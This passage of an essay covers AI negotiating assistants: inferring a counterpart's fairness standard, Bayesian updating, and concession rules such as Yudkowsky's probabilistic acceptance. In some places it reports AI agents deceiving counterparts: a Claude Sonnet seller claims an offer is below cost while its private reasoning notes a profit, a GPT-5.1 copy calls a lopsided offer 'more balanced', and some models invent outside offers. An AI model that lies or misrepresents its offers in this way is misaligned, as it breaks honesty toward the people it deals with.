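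Instructions about manner mattered less. One participant wanted coworkers to think of them as nice and "not a haggler", and another told Claude to negotiate hard and start with lowball offers. Sellers who asked for aggressive negotiation got about 6 dollars more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. After accounting for those prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions on sellers' prices. It also found no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. With 69 people, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. These agents also had hundreds of items to choose from, so a seller who met a hard bargainer could try someone else, while the two workers on the 1,000-dollar job can only deal with each other.

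The people with the weaker model mostly didn't notice that they were losing money. Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. These averages can hide unfair deals, because a deal unfair to the buyer and one unfair to the seller cancel out. But participants also ranked the two models' results similarly. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

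This weakens the main argument for the advocate, which relied on the counterpart to protect themselves by refusing bad deals. People can't refuse a bad deal that looks fair to them. If the stronger assistant doesn't limit what it takes, perhaps nobody else in the negotiation can.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports a more controlled sequel in which employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, talked briefly with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent to trade with other people's agents. Colliander puts the number of participants at 201. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also see that everyone got a book they liked.

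According to Colliander, ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Haiku with Opus improved the result by about 0.12. Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions.

According to 凤凰网, some of the cooperative agents accepted books that ranked lower for their own users so that every agent could get one. The average loss was small, but particular users got a worse book for a stranger's benefit. Many people would gladly agree to that when only a paperback is at stake, but an assistant shouldn't assume they would also give up 100 dollars of their pay.

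The agents also often misjudged what their users wanted. Participants ranked ten books themselves, and after a chat of about five minutes, an agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which may be true, but an agent with this error rate may still give up its user's first choice because it thinks that book is the fourth.

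Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their users, and less because of how they traded. In Project Deal, one agent had bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned.

### What to settle before the first offer

The assistant most urgently needs to ask about the user's reservation value, because if it gets this wrong it may accept a deal the user hates or lose one the user wanted. People tend to answer with what they think is fair, so a user who says "I won't take less than 700" may mean only that 700 is fair. The assistant can find the actual limit by asking what the user would do if the job fell through, and then whether they would prefer 650 dollars to nothing, then 600, and so on until they say no.

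The assistant can learn the user's fairness standard more easily from cases than from labels like "equal" or "proportional". For example, it can ask what each person should get if the counterpart had worked 70 hours and the user 30. A user who still says pay should follow hours probably believes it. If the user now prefers equal shares, they want whichever standard gives them more. The assistant may still ask for 700 dollars in that case, but it can't honestly tell the counterpart that the user believes in pay by hours.

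The assistant should also ask whether the user wants a limit on how much it seeks for them. For example, it could ask whether the user would want the other 800 dollars if the counterpart would accept 200. This lets the user choose between an advocate and a fair dealer, since it is the user's money and conscience that are involved. Developers could set a default limit for users who don't answer. Here 700 dollars seems defensible, because the user's own standard doesn't entitle them to more.

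The room to concede is the distance between what the assistant will propose and the worst deal it may accept without asking the user. For example, the user might let it go from 700 down to 600 on its own but want to be consulted before it goes lower. How much room it has depends partly on things the assistant can't know unless the user mentions them, such as whether the user hopes to work with the counterpart again. How the assistant should use that room against a counterpart who bluffs is a separate problem.

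Checking in gives the user more to do, and people use an assistant partly to avoid the work of negotiating. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe users of AI agents as weighing the quality of a decision against the effort the agent saves them. So, as a rough rule, the assistant should ask when the chance that the user would decide differently, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, is more than the user would pay to avoid the interruption. Suppose the user would pay 5 dollars. The assistant should ask about a 10% chance of a 100-dollar mistake, where the expected loss is 10 dollars, but not about a 40% chance of a 3-dollar mistake over a used book, where it is 1.20 dollars.

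The assistant should sometimes ask the user a question even if the current offer is within the user's limits. For example, the counterpart might say that 20 of the user's 70 hours went on redoing faulty work, or might appeal to a standard the user never considered, such as the market price. The assistant's instructions may then be based on a mistaken understanding of the job, which only the user can correct. The assistant should also be more cautious about making a final commitment that the user can't reverse than about making another counteroffer.

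The assistant can first test whether it has understood the user. Colliander reports that the Project Swap researchers compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass exams and seek the best available price. They suggested that agents may also need certification, along with a test of whether each agent has understood its client. For the 1,000-dollar job, the assistant could write down four possible outcomes: 600 dollars today, 650 after a month of argument, 550 with a promise of more work, and no deal. It could rank them privately and ask the user to do the same. The two could then discuss any pair they ranked differently before the assistant names a price to the counterpart.

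A signed document like the one Anthropic reportedly explored could record the answers. The counterpart would benefit from seeing part of it, such as the standard the user is applying and a promise that the assistant won't state anything false. Only the user and the assistant should see the reservation value and how much room there is to concede.

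## Inferring the counterpart's standard

Even if the assistant knows how far it may concede, it still has to work out what the counterpart will accept and why. A counterpart who asks for 500 of the 1,000 dollars might sincerely favor an equal split, might be citing whichever standard pays best, or might favor a proportional split but be wrong about the hours worked. The assistant needs evidence that distinguishes these cases.

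### Reasons and opening demands

A stated reason is usually the earliest evidence, and it shows which facts the counterpart wants to count. Someone who writes about working 30 hard hours is probably arguing from a different rule than someone who writes about being partners. But a reason is easy to give, whether or not it is sincere. In a transcript from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), two AI agents divide tokens in proportion to the numbers they commit to. The agent that values the tokens at 80 argues that shares proportional to true value are "arguably" the fair outcome. The agent that values them at 1 keeps proposing that both commit the same number, which would give each half.

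The reason a counterpart gives can also misdescribe its offer. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models traded and bargained. In one conversation between two copies of GPT-5.1, one copy made a counteroffer that raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%, and called it "more balanced". The other copy objected and got a more even deal. The assistant should therefore calculate the split before interpreting the stated reason.

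An opening demand may reflect a fairness standard, but it also includes room for haggling. Half is also the easiest thing to propose. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that AI agents negotiating over a shared resource requested identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and that nearly half of those rounds produced a worse result than the agents could have reached. The agents seem to have used equal division as a shortcut to avoid asking what the other side needed. So an AI counterpart that opens by asking for half may have no view about fairness at all.

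The length of the conversation can also change how fair an AI counterpart looks. Erdogan and colleagues told every agent to maximize its own gains and had pairs of the same model haggle over a price. They scored each deal by the product of the two sides' gains, scaled so that an even split scores 1. When both agents knew each other's true values, Claude Opus 5.5's deals averaged 0.24 with only one offer and one reply, about the score of a 94-to-6 split. With six messages, they averaged 0.92, about the score of a 64-to-36 split. Someone who saw only the short games would think the model much less fair than someone who saw only the longer ones.

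### Concessions and refusals

Once the counterpart starts to concede, the assistant can watch where the concessions slow down. Suppose the counterpart asks for 650 dollars, then 570, 520 and 505, and stops. The shrinking steps suggest that something is holding them near 500, the equal split. A counterpart who goes from 650 to 570 to 490 to 410 has passed the equal split without slowing, so they probably don't care much about it. Both patterns are weak evidence, because a sincere equal-splitter may take 410 rather than lose the job, and a patient bluffer can stop at 505 on purpose.

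A program that learns from concessions needs an assumption about how people concede. The method in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) assumes the opponent follows a concession-based strategy and evaluates each hypothesis about the opponent's preferences by how well it explains the latest offer. A counterpart who concedes because their rent is due tomorrow could easily mislead a program like this. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that haggle over a price, gives each simulated counterpart a hidden reservation value, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Slow concessions could come from any of these, or from a rude message the assistant has just sent.

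People can fake conviction by refusing to move at all. Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested a theory in which a few obstinate bargainers never lower their demands, which gives everyone else a reason to imitate them. The subjects in their experiment did so. In a related model by Sanktjohanser, stubborn bargainers choose their own demand and then stick to it, and no equilibrium fully separates them from flexible bargainers. Heggedal, Helland and Våge Knutsen (2022), in *The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types*, point out that outside options remove the incentive to pose as obstinate, presumably because the other side can leave. If so, firmness is better evidence of conviction when the counterpart knows that the user has another client.

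A rejection doesn't prove that an offer fell short of the counterpart's reservation value. People often turn down an acceptable offer early because they expect a better one, and AI agents sometimes reject even an acceptable final offer. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' conversations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 rejected a final offer of 26 and said it was below cost. A buyer that treated this rejection as a firm bound would conclude that the cost was above 26. The agent in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) makes this kind of inference when it haggles over a price. It narrows its estimate of the opponent's value only after an outright rejection and ignores counteroffers. Ignoring counteroffers is sensible, but the agent trusts rejections too much.

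Rejections don't show much about motives either. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, had 754 adults from one city and 623 students play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game for 20 euros. About 70% of those who rejected unequal offers divided the money equally when they were dictators, but 17% of the adults and 15% of the students among them gave the other person nothing. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* reports a similar mixture. Of 263 people who rejected at least one low offer, only 144 also paid to punish unfairness towards somebody else, and those 144 were much more generous in general. In both experiments, the researchers could tell the two kinds of rejecters apart only by looking at what they did in other decisions where fairness would cost them money.

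### Asking directly

The assistant could also just ask, which language models rarely do. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that active listening and probing questions made up 30% of the strategies people used, but less than 5% of those used by any of its models. Agents that don't ask can miss what both sides want. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of AI agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time. Each negotiation included an issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome, but 76.6% of the deals didn't include that outcome.

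"How did you get to 500?" is a good opening question, because the answer may show whether the dispute is about principle or facts. "We're partners" suggests an equal-splitter, while "we both worked about 50 hours" suggests someone who accepts proportional pay. The assistant can then ask what each side should get if the counterpart had worked 70 hours. An opportunist who sees the purpose of the question will say "still half", because a hypothetical answer doesn't reduce their share. And the Vienna students' judgments about fairness before they knew their own position didn't predict how they later bargained.

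Answers about facts need checking too. Some models in *LLM Rationalis?* invented outside offers. In the Sonnet conversation above, the seller told the buyer that 25 was below its cost, although it had noted in its private reasoning that 25 would bring a profit. The buyer, GPT-5.1, then wrote in its own reasoning that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) rates credulity from 0, for an agent that ignores everything it hears, to 4, for one that trusts claims even against its own interest. An assistant should aim for the middle of that scale, where an agent weighs claims critically.

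### A worked update

The assistant can combine such evidence using Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis and multiplies it by the chance that a counterpart who fits that hypothesis would have done what this one did. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the assistant gives each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third, and the counterpart, who worked 30 of the 100 hours, asks for an equal split. An equal-splitter would do this with probability 0.9. A proportional-splitter would do it with probability, say, 0.1, perhaps because they had the hours wrong. An opportunist would do it with probability 0.9, because an equal split pays them 200 dollars more than pay by hours. Multiplying each of these probabilities by one third gives 0.3, 0.033 and 0.3, which add up to 0.633. Dividing each product by that total gives the updated probabilities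 of the hypotheses.

Suppose the two do another job, in which the counterpart works 70 hours and the user works 30. The counterpart again asks for an equal split, although splitting the pay by hours would now give the counterpart more.

| | Equal-splitter | Proportional-splitter | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of asking for half after working 30 hours | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
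| Belief after the first job | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Chance of asking for half after working 70 hours | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Belief after the second job | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The first demand nearly rules out the proportional-splitter but doesn't distinguish the sincere equal-splitter from the opportunist, since both were equally likely to make it. The second demand does distinguish them, because it costs the counterpart 200 dollars. If the counterpart had asked for 700 on the second job, the probability that it was an opportunist would have risen to 0.82.

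A language model doesn't have to do this arithmetic internally. The system in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) uses a language model to interpret the dialogue as evidence, but keeps the update explicit so that people can check it.

Sorting people into types is a simplification. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, asked people to predict one another's choices in repeated dictator games. A model that placed others' motives on a continuous scale fitted these predictions better than over 15,000 models built on separate types. A fuller version of the example would allow for a counterpart who cares a little about equal shares and gives them up when they cost 200 dollars but not when they cost 20.

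### When a standard costs its holder

The assistant learns most from cases where the counterpart's stated standard would cost them money. Ubeda (2010), in *The Consistency of Fairness Rules*, ran an experiment with many such cases. Sixty Oxford students earned tokens by unscrambling words, and Ubeda then halved some students' earnings at random. He pooled each pair's earnings and asked both students how to divide them. Everyone did this 20 times with changing partners, so the rule that paid each student most kept changing.

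Seven students split equally in at least 17 of the 20 rounds, and 21 kept everything at least that often. Nobody divided by effort or by output that consistently. In 77% of the cases where students followed one of these fairness rules, it was the rule that paid them the most. Ubeda counted only exact matches, and so may have missed some students who divided proportionally but rounded in their own favor.

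Ubeda's totals also allow a rough check on the worked example. The seven consistent students made about half of the equal splits when that rule paid the most, and about three quarters when another rule would have paid more. This shift is in the same direction as in the example, but smaller. These were dictator games, and people who face a veto may behave differently.

The assistant doesn't always need a second job to run this test. Suppose the two workers also owe 200 dollars for software used almost entirely by the user. A counterpart who believes partners should share equally should be willing to pay 100 dollars of it. An opportunist will probably argue that each worker should pay according to use. It can also help to know how the counterpart divided the money on a past job where they did most of the work.

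A counterpart who fails the test isn't necessarily dishonest, because people can sincerely believe in standards that favor them. But the assistant mostly needs to know whether the counterpart will still follow the standard when it works against them, and in that respect a sincere but biased counterpart may look the same as a cynical one.

### Following a counterpart over time

With enough dealings, an assistant can keep updating. Damer and Gini, in *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, built a program that does this over a series of different games against the same opponent. It estimates the opponent's attitude A, a number from −1 to 1, and assumes that the opponent chooses moves by the score

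own payoff + A × the other side's payoff

An opponent's score for an outcome is their own payoff plus A times the other side's. An opponent with A = 0 doesn't care what the other side gets, one with A = 1 wants the largest total, and one with a negative A is spiteful. If an opponent could take 600 dollars and leave the program 250, but chooses an outcome where both get 500, then 500 + 500A must be more than 600 + 250A, so A is above 0.4.

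The program tracks 400 hypotheses about the opponent and reweights them after every move. This is the same Bayesian update with many more hypotheses. It then sets its own attitude 0.1 above its estimate of the opponent's, keeping it between 0 and 1. This invites cooperation while limiting what a hostile opponent can take.

The program still did well when the opponent's attitude drifted gradually, even by large amounts. Sudden changes were much harder, and the program could learn nothing useful if the opponent had more than a 5% chance in each game of switching to an unrelated attitude. An assistant might face a sudden change if the other side replaced the model behind its agent or handed the negotiation to a colleague.

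An attitude also differs from a fairness standard. In a simple division of 1,000 dollars, anyone with A below 1 scores highest by taking everything, so no point on the scale describes a person who wants exactly half. The assistant can use Damer and Gini's method to estimate how much goodwill to expect, but it has to infer the counterpart's fairness rule separately.

### The same rule with different numbers

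A counterpart can hold the user's own standard and still turn down every offer. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller and a buyer who each send an agent with a fixed rule. The seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share η of the product's value, using its own estimate of that value, m_S. The buyer's agent insists on a share σ of the value by its estimate, m_B. They can trade only if

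(1 − η) m_S ≤ (1 − σ) m_B

Suppose both sides think the buyer should keep 20% of the value. The seller's agent estimates the value at 1,000 dollars and asks for 800. The buyer's agent estimates it at 900 and will pay at most 720, so they don't trade. When both sides agree on the buyer's share, a price can satisfy both only if the seller's estimate is no higher than the buyer's.

This refusal looks like greed to the seller's agent. A limit of 720 dollars on a product worth 1,000 would mean that the buyer wants 28% of the value. An agent that infers standards from prices alone would therefore conclude that the buyer has a tougher standard, even though both sides have the same one.

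Xie separates this problem from a real conflict between rules and from a lack of evidence. The buyer objects to the estimate of 1,000, so evidence for that estimate might help, but proof that the seller's agent followed its 20% rule wouldn't. If the seller offered a 10% share and the buyer insisted on 20%, no evidence about value would settle the matter. On the $1,000 job, the assistant should likewise compare the two sides' figures for the hours before concluding that they disagree about fairness.

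Xie's agents can't depart from their rules or talk their way to a compromise, so the model probably overstates how often such deals fail.

### Knowing what the other side wants and not using it

An accurate inference doesn't help the user unless it changes what the assistant offers. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale over ten terms, such as price, delivery and warranty. In some negotiations, they gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities. By halfway through, buyers with the list described the seller's main priorities in their reasoning with an accuracy above 0.7. Even agents without the list did better than chance.

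Informed sellers nevertheless did worse. Giving the seller the list raised the buyer's result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044, on a scale where 0 is the agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal. Sellers used the information to please buyers and asked for little in return. The final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much the agents valued price. Cosentino and colleagues also had both agents state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted back. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and the share of informed pairs that failed to agree rose from 13% to 20%.

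An assistant with the same habit would infer that the counterpart believes in equal shares and immediately hand over 500 dollars. Cosentino and colleagues tested preferences, but there is no obvious reason why a model would be shrewder about fairness standards.

Finding out more can also make the bargaining harsher. Erdogan and colleagues told some agents only whether a mutually profitable price existed, and told others the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value. With six messages and failed negotiations counted as zero, exact information raised GPT-6 Sol's fairness score from 0.71 to 0.83, but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17 and GPT-5.1's by 0.2, to 0.57. With exact information, Grok agents always reached a deal, but sellers took 98.7% of the gains when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did.

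An AI counterpart that asks for more after learning the user's reservation value may have the same fairness standard as before and a better idea of what it can get. The assistant can discuss hours and principles freely to learn the counterpart's standard, but it should not reveal the user's reservation value.

### Stereotypes, haste and counterparts who learn the test

A stereotype skews the assistant's starting belief. Suppose the assistant assumes from a counterpart's nationality, which is a poor guide to an individual, that they are twice as likely to be an equal-splitter as an opportunist. Both types would demand an equal split on the first job, so that demand leaves the ratio at two to one and does nothing to correct the prejudice. Language can also mislead the assistant. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), Qwen agents played the same scenarios in English and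 Korean, and their average agreed price was 0.58 in English and 0.39 in Korean on a scale set by the two sides' targets. This comparison is shaky because it covers only negotiations that ended in a deal. But if an AI counterpart concedes more easily in Korean, that isn't evidence about the Korean speaker it represents.

The assistant can become overconfident by leaving out a hypothesis. If it considers only equal-splitters and proportional-splitters, the first demand makes it 90% sure that it has met an equal-splitter. If it also considers the opportunist, it is only 47% sure. Counting the same evidence twice makes the overconfidence worse. If the counterpart repeats that half is fair and the assistant treats the repetition as new evidence, its confidence rises from 90% to almost 99%.

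The costly test stops working well once counterparts know about it. Suppose opportunists learn to ask for an equal split half the time in the second job, instead of one time in ten. After seeing that demand, the assistant can be only 64% sure that the counterpart is an equal-splitter, and there is a 35% chance that it is an opportunist. An assistant with millions of users is especially vulnerable to this, because people and companies that often deal with it can learn what it rewards.

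Whether imitation is profitable depends on the stakes. Suppose the test job is worth 100 dollars, and a 1,000-dollar job will follow in which the counterpart works 30 of the 100 hours. An opportunist who did 70% of the work on the small job gives up 20 dollars by asking for half instead of a proportional share. If the assistant then believes they are sincere, they get 500 dollars for the large job instead of 300. The sacrifice is worthwhile if it raises their chance of getting the equal split by more than 10 percentage points. The assistant should therefore give little weight to a display of principle that cost the counterpart far less than they now stand to gain, and much more weight to one that cost about as much.

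## Conceding without rewarding unfair demands

Suppose the assistant is fairly sure the counterpart believes in equal shares, but the counterpart still wants 500 of the 1,000 dollars and the user wants 700. It makes sense to start with methods that don't give away money just because the counterpart claims it.

### Agreeing without giving in

The simplest method is to check the facts. Suppose the counterpart has emails proving that they spent another 20 hours finding the client. The hours are then 70 and 50, and the user's share under the user's own standard falls from 700 dollars to 583. The counterpart gains 117 dollars, but only by producing evidence, which would have been harder for a liar.

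An outside benchmark, such as the market price, can also help, because neither side made it up. But there are usually several benchmarks, and each side will look for the one that favors it, so they should agree on a source before either looks up the figure.

Sometimes the two parties can satisfy both standards by settling more than one matter together. Suppose they have a second 1,000-dollar job coming, on which the counterpart will work 70 hours and the user 30. Equal shares and pay by hours would each give both parties 1,000 dollars over the two jobs, so either rule will do if they use it both times. The assistant should get that promise in writing, since a counterpart who takes 500 dollars now may ask for pay by hours on the second job, when it would give them 700.

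The user and the counterpart may also value things differently. Suppose the job produced a template that the user doesn't need but the counterpart could resell for 250 dollars. If the counterpart takes the template and 300 dollars in cash, they get 550 dollars' worth, and the user gets the full 700. Someone who insists on equal shares could still object that 700 is more than 550, so this works best with people who care more about what they get than about how it compares with the other person's share.

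### What meeting in the middle rewards

If none of this works, the obvious compromise is the midpoint between 700/300 and 500/500, which gives the user 600 and the counterpart 400. It wastes nothing and many people would call it reasonable, but it rewards the counterpart for claiming more, because each extra dollar they claim raises their share by 50 cents. If they ask for 700 instead of 500, the midpoint moves to 500/500.

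The user's assistant could exaggerate too. If both sides claim the whole 1,000, the midpoint is 500/500 whatever either side believes, which is what the counterpart wanted. Bruner (2018), in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms*, also points out that splitting the difference presupposes a fairness norm. Two people who disagree about fairness may not share that norm either.

The assistant could reduce the damage by counting only claims that match a common standard. None of the standards considered so far gives the counterpart more than 500 dollars, so the midpoint would never give the user less than 600. But a counterpart who privately believes in pay by hours could still pretend to believe in equal shares and collect 400 dollars instead of 300.

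### Bargaining over the rule

In metabargaining, the parties bargain over which rule to use, and a fixed procedure turns their two rules into a deal. Van Damme (1986) introduced the idea in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, and Bruner adapts it. Each side first applies its own rule. If the results differ, they remove every deal that gives someone more than either rule recommends for them. They then apply their rules again to the remaining deals.

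On the job, neither rule gives the user more than 700 or the counterpart more than 500, so the two rule out any split that exceeds those limits. But 700/300 and 500/500 both remain. Pay by hours still selects 700/300 and equal shares still selects 500/500, so the procedure makes no progress and ends without a deal. Bruner calls rules like this obstinate because they select the same deal however many other options are removed.

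Other rules do change their recommendations. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. At first either side could get 1,000, so the rule recommends 500/500. Suppose the counterpart uses it against a user who insists on pay by hours, which gives 700/300. After the first cut, the user could get at most 700 and the counterpart at most 500, so the rule now recommends 583/417. That lowers the counterpart's limit to 417, and the next recommendations are 627/373 and then 652/348. Repeating this moves the counterpart to 700/300, even though it has heard no argument for pay by hours.

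This procedure rewards the side whose rule allows fewer concessions, and if both rules allow too few, there is no deal. Bruner asks which of four well-known rules would survive in a population where people copy whatever earns the most. Only the utilitarian rule, which picks the largest total, could always survive when small groups used one of the others. But it can't settle how to divide 1,000 dollars, because every division has the same total.

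Van Damme's main result is that, of the rules he allows, only Nash's product of gains is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, also arrived at Nash's rule while allowing every bargaining solution as a choice. Nash's rule may therefore seem neutral, but it gives each side 500 regardless of the hours. Van Damme also requires every rule to treat the two sides alike when their possible payoffs are alike, which excludes the user's standard. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's mechanism can waste part of the surplus, and proposed a modified one. Metabargaining could suit two programs that already divide by formula, but it doesn't protect the user from a counterpart who deliberately picks a rule that concedes little.

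### Accepting less only if the other side also gets less

Yudkowsky proposed a different kind of concession in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). An agent works out what each side should get by its own standard of fairness. It may then accept less than its own fair share, but only if the other side also gets less than its fair share by that same standard.

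In the post's example, each agent gets 12 points if both cooperate fully and 8 if neither cooperates. The first agent thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks it should get 13 and the first should get 11. Accepting that split would reward the second agent for its standard. The first agent can instead accept an outcome where it gets 10 and the second gets 11. Both then do better than 8, but the second gets less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing with the first.

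The user's standard, pay by hours, gives the counterpart 300 dollars for the job. The assistant can't accept a 500/500 split, or even 600/400 in the user's favor, because both give the counterpart more than that. It could accept a deal in which each side takes 290 dollars and the other 420 goes to a charity that neither cares about. A counterpart who sincerely believes in equal splits would get an equal share and be 290 dollars better off than with no deal. Someone only pretending to believe in them would gain nothing by it, since accepting pay by hours would have brought 300 dollars.

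Yudkowsky suggests preparing a list of deals, each worse for the agent itself and slightly worse for the other side than the one before. The user's list might be 700/300, 600/290, 500/280. The counterpart makes a similar list starting from 500/500, and the two look for a deal that both can accept. The assistant shouldn't make its list more generous to counterparts whose standards favor themselves more, because then counterparts could gain by claiming such a standard.

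### The same rule as a lottery

Few people will agree to give away 420 dollars, and a counterpart who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer leaves no room for it. The assistant can get much the same effect by accepting the offer only some of the time. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, works this out for 10 dollars and a responder who thinks 5 each is fair. The responder accepts an offer of q dollars below 5 with probability

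p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

An offer of 4 then succeeds about 83% of the time. The proposer, who would keep 6, expects about 4.98, slightly less than the 5 they could have had for certain.

For the job, the assistant takes the amount the user's standard gives the counterpart, divides it by the amount the counterpart asks for, and accepts with a probability just below the result. If the counterpart offers a 500/500 split, the probability is just under 300/500, or 0.6. On average, each side then gets just under 300 dollars, and about 400 dollars of joint value is lost.

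| Counterpart asks for | Chance of acceptance, just under | Counterpart expects, just under | User expects, about | Lost on average, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | certain | exactly 300 | 700 | 0 |
| 400 | 75% | 300 | 450 | 250 |
| 500 | 60% | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| 600 | 50% | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 700 | 43% | 300 | 129 | 571 |

The chance must be just under 60%, because at exactly 60% the counterpart would expect 300 dollars either way and might as well try for 500. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, notes that an early comment on the 2013 post proposed the lottery but left out the small reduction below 60%.

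A counterpart who knows the rule and cares only about money will offer 700/300, because any larger demand brings them slightly less on average. The user's standard then prevails without a lottery, but only because the user's assistant answers last. Suppose instead that the assistant had to make the single offer, and the counterpart used the same rule with equal shares as the standard. The counterpart would accept a 700/300 split with a chance just under 500/700, or 71%. That offer would bring the user just under 500 on average, so the assistant would do best to offer an equal split.

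The rule also works for responders with unreasonable standards. A responder who calls 9 dollars out of 10 a fair share could use the same formula to get 9 from a purely selfish proposer. Yudkowsky's remedy is to let the proposer randomize too. A proposer who believes in equal shares can offer 9 dollars half the time and 1 dollar otherwise. A responder who accepts only 9 then gets 4.50 on average, less than the 5 dollars from an equal split.

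### When both sides refuse to be exploited

Nonexploited bargaining generalizes Yudkowsky's rule. Each player has a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. This set may include outcomes in which the player exploits others. The procedure considers only the outcomes in every player's fair set and picks one that is Pareto optimal among them, meaning that no other outcome in the overlap would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

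The central result is that the players' fair sets always overlap if each set meets two requirements. Whatever the other players do, a player must have some response that leaves it unexploited by its own standard. These acceptable responses must also form a convex set that varies continuously enough not to jump suddenly when the others change their behavior slightly. The proof combines everyone's acceptable responses into one mapping and applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a combination of actions in which each player's action is an acceptable response to the others, so nobody is exploited. To find a Pareto optimal outcome in the overlap, the proof selects the outcomes that are best for the first player, then the best of those for the second, and so on.

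The same idea works on the job if the two sides can leave money unclaimed. Suppose each side lowers what it allows the other by 10 cents for every dollar it falls short of its own fair share. If the user gets u dollars and the counterpart c, the two conditions are

c ≤ 300 − 0.1(700 − u) and u ≤ 500 − 0.1(500 − c)

The best deal that meets both gives the user about 478 dollars and the counterpart about 278. It leaves 244 dollars unclaimed, much less than the 400 dollars lost on average with the one-sided lottery.

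If the 10-cent penalty shrinks towards zero, the deal approaches 500 for the user and 300 for the counterpart, so each side gets what the other considers fair. Armstrong proposed this version in reply to the 2013 post. The two sides could reach the same averages without discarding cash by drawing lots, with a 50% chance of 700/300, a 30% chance of 500/500 and a 20% chance of no deal.

Armstrong's version wastes less, but each side's payoff depends entirely on what the other side allows. The user's assistant could cut the counterpart to 200 dollars out of spite, or threaten to, and the user would still get 500. With the 10-cent penalty, every dollar the assistant takes off the counterpart's allowance costs the user about 10 cents. Even that small loss gives a selfish agent a reason not to make the cut.

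### How much of the surplus has to go

Throwing away 400 dollars out of 1,000 is a poor way to settle an honest disagreement, but Yudkowsky argues that some waste is unavoidable. He cites a proof by Armstrong that no bargaining method can use the whole surplus without giving someone a reason to lie about how much they value the outcomes. He chose the gently sloping lottery to waste as little as possible while keeping negotiators honest.

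The waste is also smaller in many cases. If the counterpart asks for 310 dollars instead of 300, the assistant accepts about 97% of the time, and the average loss is about 32 dollars. The chance of refusing can be tiny when a breakdown would hurt the other side badly. In Samin's example, two drivers are heading towards each other, and each loses 100 points if they crash. If the other driver refuses to swerve, hoping to get 5 points instead of a fair 2, staying on course 3% of the time is enough.

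Another approach is to make a breakdown less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each user has a favorite time slot, worth 3 to that user and 1 to the other, and a third slot is worth 1 to both. If each assistant insists on its own user's favorite, nobody meets. The assistants can instead run programs that read each other's code, detect that their demands clash, and switch to the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about each side's beliefs, both sides prefer programs that guarantee each of them at least what it would get from its least favorite efficient deal.

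That guarantee doesn't help the user on the 1,000-dollar job. The efficient deal the user likes least gives the counterpart everything, so the user is guaranteed only what they would get without a deal, which is nothing. The guarantee would help if failed talks led to a lawsuit that cost both sides money, because then the programs could avoid the lawsuit. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can't be improved in general, since a side that is confident enough of getting its favorite deal will still hold out for it.

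Making a failed negotiation less damaging can also encourage tougher demands. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, compares this to moral hazard, where insured people take more risks. He writes that one of the 2024 paper's programs needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. He also reports that current models mostly reason poorly about these methods, so a developer shouldn't expect an assistant to come up with them unprompted.

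### Counteroffers and hidden values

The lottery works for a single final offer, but most negotiations allow several. Suppose the assistant draws lots separately for each offer, and the counterpart asks for 700 dollars, then 600, then 500, and finally 300, stopping as soon as the assistant accepts. The counterpart would get about 591 dollars on average, nearly twice what the rule was supposed to allow.

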